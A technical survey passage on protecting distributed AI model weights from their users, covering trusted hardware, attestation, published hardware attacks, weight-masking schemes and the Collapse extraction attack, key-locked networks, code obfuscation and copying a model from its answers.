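A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Like the hardware behind a one-time program, it must withstand tampering by whoever holds it, but it can run the whole model instead of only handing out keys. The weights are sent encrypted and are decrypted only inside the TEE. If the hardware works as intended, the user can send prompts and read answers but learns nothing else, which is what virtual black-box obfuscation was meant to achieve. The impossibility proof of Barak and colleagues does not apply, because their attacker needs a working copy of the protected program to feed to another program, and the user's copy works only inside an approved chip.

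### What each party wants

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for running language models on trusted hardware. The design involves the model's owner, the user, and the service provider that runs the machines. The owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two, and the user wants to do the same with prompts and answers. The provider wants to assure the owner and the user that it can't see any of this.

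The paper also covers models that customers run on their own premises. The customer is then both user and provider, so the model's owner needs protection from the customer, who controls the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic chose hardware because they considered homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale and speed that inference requires. Without homomorphic encryption, the program has to work on unencrypted weights and prompts, so the hardware must hide them while the program runs. The hardware also prevents the operator from changing the program, so the owner does not need the separate proof of computation that homomorphic encryption requires.

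### One launch in order

Before the first launch, the owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key service. The parties also agree on a loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model. The loader is not secret and must not contain any of the owner's secrets, because anyone can take its file apart. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the launch then goes like this:

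1. The user's machine copies the encrypted weights and starts the loader inside the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it starts, called a measurement.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the temporary public key. This is remote attestation, and the signature leads back to the chip's maker.
3. The loader sends the statement to the key service over an encrypted connection.
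4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved loader. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The machine's operating system can see this message but cannot decrypt it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE. If a GPU runs the model, the GPU must have its own protected mode, and the loader encrypts the weights again to send them there.
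6. The user sends a prompt and receives a readable answer.

With trusted hardware, the owner can build a permission check into the loader. A user could delete such a check from an ordinary program, but deleting it from the loader changes the measurement, so the user gets no key. The owner's server has to take part in each launch, but it has to take part in each answer only if the owner wants to approve every prompt.

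The loader can also count the model's answers. Restarting the loader would reset a counter held in memory, but it needs the key again after each restart, and the owner can count or refuse these requests. Refusing a key does not stop a loader that is already running, so an owner who wants to end access quickly has to build regular check-ins into the loader.

The measurement identifies which program is running but not whether that program is safe. A loader with a bug could leak the weights through its ordinary outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to audit the source code and build it reproducibly, so that each can compile it and check that the result matches the published file. When someone finds a flaw in an old loader, the owner must withdraw approval from that version, or an attacker can start it to obtain the key. A cloud company that hosts both the model and the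 key service could also bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that it consists of a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 tests. The model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change. According to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the standard "protects the model from the customer", the reverse of what earlier confidential AI did.

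The standard requires the protected program to first request a single-use challenge from the key broker. The processor's attestation, and the GPU's where the builder requires it, must include that challenge along with the measurement and the key for the reply. This prevents a user from replaying an old attestation. The broker also checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. CryptoTensors, the encrypted file format of Zhu and colleagues, also used a key broker, but it relied on software that the user could edit to enforce the rules on the user's machine.

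OPAQUE says the exchange has run on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on Microsoft and Google cloud servers with AMD and Intel processors in confidential mode. The company also built the software kit twice, independently, and got identical output across 5,948 files.

The public tests establish much less. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A builder therefore has to test the actual machine separately. Even then, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't prove that the chip produced it, since an attacker who had extracted the chip's key could produce one too.

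### Speed on current hardware

GPU enclaves are now commercially available, so the remark by Cheng and colleagues in *OML* that they were not is out of date. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 in confidential mode rented from Azure, and Google Cloud also offered one. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have such a mode too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs with protection on and off on the same machine. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and measured only speed, not security.

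| Measured by | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |
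| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode, and the losses come from communication. Encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands the GPU work. In one test with standard software, a model needed about 185 such handovers for each step of text generation, which lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Bundling the work into fewer handovers removes most of this delay. The 34–39 per cent loss occurs because the standard software in confidential mode has to wait for each new token to return from the GPU before it can continue. A patch lets it work during the transfer again. Encrypting the traffic between chips also slows models spread over several GPUs.

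Other measurements show the same dependence on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead on an H200 was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as both grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput between runs with and without protection, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

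Even the worst of these losses is tiny compared with the slowdown from cryptography. A 3 per cent loss of throughput gives an ε_overhead of about 0.03 in *OML*'s overhead condition, and a 39 per cent loss gives about 0.64. For TurboFHE on one H100, ε_overhead was about 20,000, even though the system did not encrypt the weights.

Home users need specific hardware to use this protection. According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia supported confidential mode only on the H100 and B100, not on older or less powerful GPUs, and an H100 cost about $30,000. The GPU also needs a processor with its own TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) considers the H100 a poor fit for devices outside data centres for these reasons. Server processors can run small models without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B inside Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Throughput fell by 5.5 to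 10.7 per cent, but the model still generated text faster than people read.

### Trusting the maker and the host

The owner has to trust the chip's maker completely, since the maker certifies the keys that sign attestations and writes the firmware that enforces the isolation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's counterpart to TDX, lists AMD, its firmware and the cryptography as trusted, and other customers, the network and storage as untrusted. In this model, the customer trusts the cloud company with the physical machine but not with the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

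A user who runs a distributed model on their own computer has both roles. The model's owner then has to trust the user at least not to open the computer's case, even though the lock is meant to restrain that user.

Attestation also doesn't cover everything. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Blackwell chips encrypt the links and, according to Chrapek and colleagues, the memory too. But a model spread over several Blackwell GPUs depends on software on the host to manage the connections between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer could verify that each GPU was in protected mode, but could not verify this software, its configuration or the routing tables it had set.

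Trusted hardware is also vulnerable to side channels, which are observable effects of a computation, such as its timing or pattern of memory use, that reveal something about the data. Nvidia restricts precise timers and disables detailed profiling in confidential mode to close some of these channels. Memory encryption can also leak information. In current server TEEs, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the ciphertexts can recognise repeated values.

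Some attacks need no physical access at all. They do need privileged control over the host, which a user automatically has on their own machine:

- StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released microcode updates for its main server chips in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
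- Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. It succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind an AMD chip's attestation key with software alone.

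A key service can refuse to release keys to machines that lack the latest updates. This helps if the owner learns of a flaw before a customer exploits it, but it cannot recover weights that have already left a TEE.

### Physical attacks

Attacks that an update cannot fix are more serious for distributed weights. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which a device between the processor and its memory records encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

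Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had all current updates and a fully trusted status. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that any program on any computer is running inside a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from another computer while their own programs ran unprotected. A key service that accepts a forged statement would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. Until the maker or the owner blocked its attestation key, one compromised chip elsewhere would be enough, and the attacker would not have to break into the TEE that holds the model.

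*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small device that makes writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because server TEEs check that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attacker needs software control of the server, brief physical access and a device that costs under $200. In principle, an attacker could exploit the missing check to stop a model's usage counter from advancing. One-time programs in software fail for a similar reason, because restoring an old copy resets the counter.

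Intel and AMD both replied that their protection does not cover such attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position on physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Both companies took the same view of DDRop. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory.

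The remaining defence is to check that the machine is held by someone trustworthy. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes verifying which organisation manages a machine, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Ordinary attestation does not establish who holds the machine. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine TEE to a compromised machine. None of the seven methods the team tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Location checks are useful when the customer rents space in a well-run data centre, but they do not reassure an owner about a machine at the customer's home, since a correct check would only confirm that the customer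 has it.

### A chip compared with a hardness assumption

Encryption based on learning with errors is secure if nobody finds an efficient way to solve noisy equations, while a TEE is secure if a particular chip resists attack by the person who has it. Either assumption could fail. Mathematicians anywhere can work on the equations without buying equipment, and their years of failed attempts give some reason to trust the encryption. Attackers have repeatedly broken TEEs on products in use, and the equipment for TEE.fail and DDRop cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD do not claim that their server chips withstand physical attack, so an owner who relies on a TEE in a customer's home is assuming protection that the manufacturers do not promise.

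The two kinds of security also have different aims. Cryptographers try to make an attack take impossibly long, and can increase the margin by choosing larger parameters. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants breaking into a TEE to be "not an economically or logically viable attack". A TEE that a $200 device can break falls far short of that standard when it protects weights that cost millions of dollars to train, unless something else keeps attackers away from the machine. In a data centre, guards, cameras and the provider's reputation keep them away. At home, the customer can work undisturbed for months and needs to succeed only once, because nobody can recall a readable copy.

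Trusted hardware still depends on cryptographic assumptions, since a TEE relies on encryption for the weight file and on signatures for attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store encrypted weights until a future advance, such as a large quantum computer, makes decryption possible. A system can also be insecure even when its mathematical assumption is sound, as the CKKS key-recovery attacks showed. Owners can often repair a flawed cryptographic system with new software, but a flaw in a chip's memory encryption lasts until the customer replaces the chip.

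Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends TEEs for models whose theft would be especially harmful, but only if the TEEs protect against physical attacks, a requirement that current server TEEs cannot meet. An earlier version of Intel's technology for personal computers resisted the kind of attack used in TEE.fail because its encryption changed with every write. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, about 3 per cent of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits per weight. An owner could keep a small part of the model inside such a TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU, but would need another way to protect the weights outside the TEE.

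## Disguised weights and networks trained to need a key

A small TEE, a protected area of a processor, can keep a few secrets but has no room for a language model. Researchers have therefore proposed leaving disguised weights on an ordinary GPU and keeping only the means of undoing the disguise in the TEE. Others either train a network to need a secret key or scramble the program that runs it, using no special hardware for the disguise. These methods are much faster than homomorphic encryption, but almost none has a proof that removing the disguise is hard. The evidence for their security is mostly that attempts to break them have failed.

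### Masking a matrix

A mask changes the weights before the GPU receives them, and the TEE corrects the GPU's result afterwards. Suppose a layer has a weight matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct result is (5 × 1 + 6 × 3, 5 × 2 + 6 × 4) = (23, 34). With a mask, the calculation goes like this:

1. The TEE adds a secret matrix L with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The sum has rows (4, 3) and (9, 6).
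2. It multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 10, which gives rows (8, 30) and (18, 60).
3. It swaps the columns and hands the GPU a matrix with rows (30, 8) and (60, 18).
4. The GPU multiplies (5, 6) by this matrix and returns (510, 148).
5. The TEE swaps the two numbers back and divides them by 2 and 10, which gives (74, 51).
6. It subtracts the contribution of L, which is (51, 17), and gets (23, 34).

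The last step takes little computation because both rows of L are multiples of (3, 1). The first is 1 × (3, 1) and the second is 2 × (3, 1), so the TEE only has to compute 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and multiply (3, 1) by 17. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the GPU would do nearly 17 million multiplications per token and the TEE only about 12,000 multiplications and divisions.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call such a pair of operations an obfuscation primitive. If O is the masking operation, R the recovery operation and X the input, the pair has to meet three conditions:

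- Correctness: R(X · O(W)) = XW for every X and W.
- Efficiency: masking and recovery together take far less work than computing XW.
- Extraction resistance: an attacker who sees the masked weights cannot build a substitute that is nearly as accurate as the owner's model.

Efficiency rules out the most obvious mask. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but to remove it the TEE would have to multiply the input by a full random matrix, which is as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use masks with little structure to undo. Zhou and colleagues found four kinds in seven published schemes:

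| Mask | What it does to the weights | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Adds noise to a small fraction of them | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank | Adds a matrix built from a few rows and columns, like L | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |

They also proved that every efficient combination of these masks has the form

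(W + S + L) · D · Π,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Two permutations in a row amount to one permutation, for example, and a low-rank matrix stays low-rank after scaling. Using more layers of the same masks therefore gives a designer nothing fundamentally new. Zhou and colleagues call this form the "security boundary" of the four masks. It is the strongest combination of them, but the theorem does not say that it is secure.

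### Why cheap masks fail

Zhou and colleagues test security with an extraction game. The owner starts from a public model, fine-tunes it on private data, and installs the masked result on the attacker's device. The attacker knows the public model, sees everything that passes through the GPU, and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1 per cent of the training data, but cannot compromise the TEE. The attacker wins by producing a model whose accuracy on the task is at most 5 percentage points below the owner's. A copy can therefore win even if it makes different mistakes from the original, whereas the extraction game in *OML* compares individual answers.

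Scaling and permutation preserve the proportions within each column. In the example, W's first column is (1, 3), and multiplying it by 2 gives (2, 6), where the second number is still three times the first. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the public model might have (1.1, 2.9) in the same place. The attacker can recognise the masked column by its proportions and estimate the scaling by comparing its size with that of the public column. With 768 numbers in a column, as in the smaller models that Zhou and colleagues tested, an accidental match is very unlikely.

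A sparse mask leaves most weights readable. NNSplitter, for example, changes only about 0.002 per cent of them. A low-rank mask changes nearly all the weights, but only in a few directions. Every column of L is a multiple of (1, 2), so twice its first number minus its second is always zero. Adding L to W therefore leaves this combination unchanged in every column. In the first column, it is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 before L is added and 2 × 4 − 9 = −1 after. In a column of 768 numbers, a mask of rank 2 leaves 766 independent combinations like this unchanged.

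Some schemes replace their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot study any one mask for long. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the masks can make extraction easier. The weights stay the same, so each replacement gives the attacker another view of them, and comparing the views helps separate the weights from the masks.

The attacker also doesn't need to recover every weight exactly, because fine-tuning on a small set of examples corrects many of the remaining errors.

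### What the attack recovered

Zhou and colleagues ran their attack, Collapse, on BERT-Base, ViT-Base (an image classifier), and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across ten combinations of model and task, the unprotected models averaged 91.1 per cent accuracy. An attacker who ignored the masked weights and fine-tuned the public model on the same small set of examples averaged 62.5 per cent.

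| Protection | Average accuracy with the masked weights as they are | Average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four masks together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

The attack recovered 96 to 98 per cent of the advantage that the owner's model had over the fine-tuned public model. In all 60 tests, the copy was within 3 percentage points of the unprotected model, inside the 5-point limit. These schemes can look secure because someone who simply loads the masked weights gets a worse model than the free one, as the middle column shows.

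Each figure comes from a single run, and the tasks were classification, not text generation. The comparison with the public model is also weak. The smaller Qwen model scored only 51 per cent on a two-way sentiment task after fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, so a more careful attacker might have done much better without the masked weights. This does not affect the main result that the copies were almost as good as the originals.

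Every protected model in the tests was a fine-tuned version of a public one, which for some owners is a more important limitation. If an owner trained a model from scratch and never published a related version, the attacker would have no public model to use as a reference. The masks would still preserve the same proportions, but the experiments do not show how accurately the attacker could copy the model from those proportions alone.

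Masking also does not guarantee near-normal speed. Softmax, normalisation and similar steps stay in the TEE, so data must pass between the TEE and the GPU repeatedly in every layer. In a prototype by Zhou and colleagues, one block of BERT-Base took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak, of which the GPU's arithmetic took only about 6. Transferring data and undoing the masks took most of the rest. The TEE ran Python code, so a better-engineered version would probably be faster.

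### Newer masks

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger mask that mixes pairs of columns and also the rows, so that no column the attacker sees has the proportions of any single original column. With this mask, the attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning the public model. The prototype took 903 milliseconds per block, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

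However, they ran the old attack without adapting it to the new mask, and they claim no formal guarantee. The individual results also vary widely around the average. On the sentiment task, the copy of the smaller Qwen model reached 66.9 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the fine-tuned public model. Each test was run only once, so this gap could be due to chance, but the masked weights could also still be leaking information.

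Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, mask both sides of each matrix with random matrices that have no simple structure. To keep this affordable, they choose the masks so that each layer removes the mask left by the layer before it. The TEE then has to act only at the beginning and the end. In a miniature version, each layer has one weight, the weights are 3 and 4, and the input is 7:

1. The TEE picks the secret numbers 2, 5 and 10. It publishes 3 × 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and 4 × 10 ÷ 5 = 8 as the masked weights.
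2. It multiplies the input by 2 and gives the GPU 14.
3. The GPU computes 14 × 7.5 = 105 and then 105 × 8 = 840.
4. The TEE divides 840 by 10 and gets 84, which is 7 × 3 × 4.

On a laptop, models up to GPT-2 XL took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run with Amulet as without protection. Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model inside the TEE. These times exclude preparing fresh masks for every inference, which takes 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. If every pass through the model needs a fresh set, preparing the masks for a 500-token answer from that model would take six minutes, although the device can do this in advance while idle.

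Mao and colleagues make a much stronger security claim than the designers of other masks. They state that an attacker can learn nothing about the weights from the masked model, however much computing power the attacker has. The proof assumes that every original matrix is equally likely once the attacker has seen the masked one, which is false for masks that multiply ordinary numbers. A matrix of zeros, for instance, stays a matrix of zeros. Masked values are also evidence about weights that aren't zero. In a layer with a single weight and masks drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, as in Amulet, a weight of 10 gives a masked value larger than 1 (ignoring the sign) 95 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for a weight of 0.001.

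Amulet also leaks information between the layers. GPT-2 and BERT use an activation function called GELU, which the GPU can only compute correctly on the real activations. Amulet therefore gives the GPU the real values, shuffled and mixed with other numbers. Neither leak amounts to a working attack, and two-sided masks may well be harder to break than the older ones. But the claim of zero leakage is wrong, so Amulet needs the same kind of testing as any other unproven mask.

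*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image networks, whose weights form small filters that slide across a picture. Its scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret combination of shared filters from each original filter, adds decoy filters and shuffles the order. The TEE keeps the information needed to recombine the results. If the original filters were the single numbers 7 and 9, and the secret combination came to 5, the GPU would receive 2 and 4 along with the shared filters and the decoys.

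In the efficient version of ConvShatter, the TEE subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, so the differences between filters stay the same. In the example, 9 − 7 and 4 − 2 are both 2. Apart from the decoys, this is a low-rank mask with a permutation, and Collapse defeated stronger combinations than that. Nobody has reported running Collapse on ConvShatter, and the decoys might hinder the attack.

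Zheng and colleagues report that copies attackers made using the masked weights were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made without them. But an attacker can discard the masked weights, so a ratio below 1 shows only that using them was a bad choice. ConvShatter ran at about 71 per cent of the speed of an ordinary TEE–GPU system, compared with 56 per cent for GroupCover, an earlier scheme. The abstract gives a 16 per cent reduction in overhead, followed by a leftover drafting note to replace the figure with the real value.

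### Equivariant encryption

Equivariant encryption is meant to avoid the need for a TEE by using only disguises under which the non-linear steps are equivariant. This means that applying a step to a disguised input gives the same result as applying it to the original input and then disguising the output. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Encrypted Large Model Inference* and claim that it adds almost no running time.

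Reordering works for any function applied to each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (−1, 2) into (0, 2) and the swapped pair (2, −1) into (2, 0), the same result swapped. Mixing numbers generally fails. Adding −1 and 2 before applying ReLU gives 1, but adding them afterwards gives 2. Designers who need exact results are therefore mostly limited to reordering and, for some functions, scaling.

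A permutation can be weak even if it has a huge number of possible keys. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces. Zhou and colleagues showed a similar weakness in TransLinkGuard's permuted weights, but they did not test equivariant encryption.

Buban and colleagues designed the method mainly to hide a user's data from an untrusted server, so using it to hide an owner's weights from the user would need a separate security argument. The evidence for the method's security comes from them, and there is no known independent assessment.

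### Networks trained to need a key

An owner can also make a secret key part of the training. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava assign a secret bit to each protected neuron. If the bit is 1, the neuron reverses the sign of its weighted sum before applying the activation function. Training takes these reversals into account, so the resulting weights work only with the right key.

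For example, a neuron might need to output 5 for the input (3, 1). With a key bit of 0, the weights (2, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5, and ReLU leaves the 5 unchanged. With a key bit of 1, training could instead produce the weights (−2, 1). The weighted sum is then −5, and the key flips its sign to give 5 before ReLU. Without the key, ReLU receives −5 and outputs 0. Across a whole network, these errors make the answers useless. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, running the model without the key reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 percentage points.

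The key is stored in a chip that authorised users buy, and the owner can publish the weights openly. But anyone who learns the key can remove the lock permanently by reversing the signs of the affected weights. In the example, (−2, 1) becomes (2, −1), and the neuron works without a key. The scheme therefore relies on hardware that hides a secret from its user, as a TEE does.

Two other designs from 2020 apply the key elsewhere. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone MaungMaung and Hitoshi Kiya train the network on images whose pixels have been shuffled within small blocks, so a user needs the key to shuffle new images in the same way. Anyone with the key can add the shuffle to the program as a fixed first step and pass on a model that needs no key. In *Deep-Lock*, Alam and colleagues encrypt each weight of a trained network, so the program has to decrypt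 the weights before using them. All three teams reported that their locks resisted fine-tuning by unauthorised users, but they ran the tests themselves.

*Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme that adds a key after training and needs no special hardware. KeyObf multiplies the weights of selected layers by secret factors. If a factor is 0.25, the program must later multiply by 4 to restore the correct size. KeyObf splits this 4 into 0.2 × 20, stores the 0.2 in the published model, and puts the 20 in an encrypted credential that only an authorised user's key can open.

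Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six image classifiers. With the correct key and credential, average accuracy was 71.38 per cent, compared with 71.39 per cent for the original models. Without the key and credential, the software will not run the model. A user who removes that check still does not have the missing factors, so the numbers inside the network are the wrong size. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, almost entirely because of the scheme's other disguises.

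KeyObf protects a model better against someone who steals the file than against a customer. All customers receive the same secret factors, and only the encryption around them differs. The program has to decrypt the factors to use them, so a customer who reads them from memory can multiply them into the model and share a copy that needs neither key nor credential. Song and colleagues assume that customers may study the file but will not deliberately share their keys. Even a thief without a key still has the proportions between weights, because the missing factors only scale them.

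None of these keys gives the owner a say over individual prompts.

### Disguised code

The third family disguises the program that runs the model. KeyObf does some of this too. It renames operations ("Conv2D" becomes "wripyx", for example), adds connections that have no effect on the answer, and moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled program. According to *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), earlier tools of this kind either leave the data readable while the program runs or protect only linear operations.

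Hu and colleagues instead disguise the arithmetic. Programmers have long replaced simple whole-number calculations with equivalent ones that mix arithmetic and logic. For example, x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y), where XOR marks the binary digits that differ and AND marks those that are 1 in both numbers. For 5 and 3 (101 and 011 in binary), XOR gives 6 and AND gives 1, so the result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

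This doesn't work directly on the floating-point numbers in a neural network, because a computer stores their sign, size and digits in separate fields. The new tool, FLOB, first scales them up to whole numbers. To add 3.75 and 1.5, it can multiply both by 4 to get 15 and 6. XOR then gives 9 and AND gives 6, so the sum is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21, and dividing by 4 gives 5.25. FLOB also disguises multiplication, by first turning it into a series of shifts and additions. Representing every ordinary 32-bit floating-point number exactly as a scaled whole number takes 278 bits. Developers can limit the slowdown by disguising only some operations.

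Hu and colleagues tested FLOB on five image models and two language models. A standard reverse-engineering tool correctly identified 4.51 per cent of the operations on average, about 33 percentage points less than with NeuroShield, an earlier obfuscator.

This result is better evidence about the architecture, which is often public for language models, than about the weights. In the example program that Hu and colleagues print, the disguised routine receives ordinary floating-point numbers and converts them itself. A user who can watch the program run could try to read the numbers as the routine receives them, without untangling the arithmetic that follows. Hu and colleagues describe the purpose of obfuscation as making reverse engineering harder, not preventing it.

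### Which claims outsiders have tested

Many researchers study how to protect models on users' devices, but fewer study attacks on those protections. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property such as model weights, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

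Several designers have tested other teams' schemes to show that a new one was necessary:

| Scheme | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | Zhou and colleagues | Copies within 3 percentage points of the unprotected model |
| Magnitude | Zheng and colleagues | Copies 2.44 times as accurate as those made without the masked weights |
| Soter | Zheng and colleagues | 2.25 times |
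| ShadowNet | Zheng and colleagues | 1.95 times |
| GroupCover | Zheng and colleagues | 1.14 times |
| DynaMO, a code obfuscator | Song and colleagues | A tool extracted 51.6% of the weights from the running program |
| NeuroShield | Hu and colleagues | A tool identified about 37% of the operations |

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, stealing an unprotected model gave a ratio of 2.60, so Magnitude and Soter provided little protection. GroupCover did much better, but it mixes weights in groups chosen by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to guess these groups from the public model.

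The published results for Amulet, ConvShatter, KeyObf, FLOB and the extended mask of Zhou and colleagues come from their own designers. Such results have been a poor guide in the past. The ArrowCloak paper broke schemes based on permutation and scaling, then proposed ArrowCloak as a more secure replacement. The LoRO paper likewise attacked permutation, scaling and sparse masks before proposing a low-rank one. Both replacements appeared in 2025, and Collapse defeated both in 2026.

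## Copying a model from its authorised answers

A user can copy a locked model from its answers without breaking the lock. Suppose the model is the rule 3x + 2, a perfect lock hides it, and the user pays for two answers. The answers are 5 for x = 1 and 8 for x = 2. Only one straight line passes through both points, so the user now knows the rule and needs no further permissions. Obfuscation, encryption and trusted hardware can't prevent this, because they protect the file, and the user learned the rule from answers the owner agreed to release.

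A language model is far more complicated than a straight line, but its answers also follow patterns across prompts, and a second model can learn these patterns from examples. Only a table of unrelated answers cannot be copied this way, because knowing some entries does not help predict the others.

### Two theorems about authorised answers

*OML* states in Theorem 1 that no permission-gated model is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permission tokens. If the number of possible prompts is finite, the attacker asks for every answer and stores them all in a table. If it is infinite, the attacker fits a function to random examples, and the error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The theorem is correct but has little practical meaning, since a table for 1,000-token prompts would need about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ rows. It applies equally to hosted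 services.

Theorem 3 gives a number. It considers an attacker who receives answers to N randomly drawn prompts, and who knows a class of functions that includes the owner's model M. The attacker picks the function in the class that fits the answers best. If

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is at most ε. The quantities are:

- ε, the error that the attacker will accept, for outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
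- δ, the chance that an unlucky sample of prompts leads to a worse copy.
- d, the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs at which someone can set thresholds so that functions in the class fall above and below them in every combination. For straight lines d is 2, because no three thresholds allow all eight combinations.
- C, a constant that the theorem does not specify.

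The proof relies on the standard result that, once the sample size N is big enough, every function in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on new prompts. M has no error on the sample, so the best-fitting function has none either, and its error on new prompts must be small.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner "must enforce" a limit on authorised answers below a bound of this form.

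### Why the bound is a poor query cap

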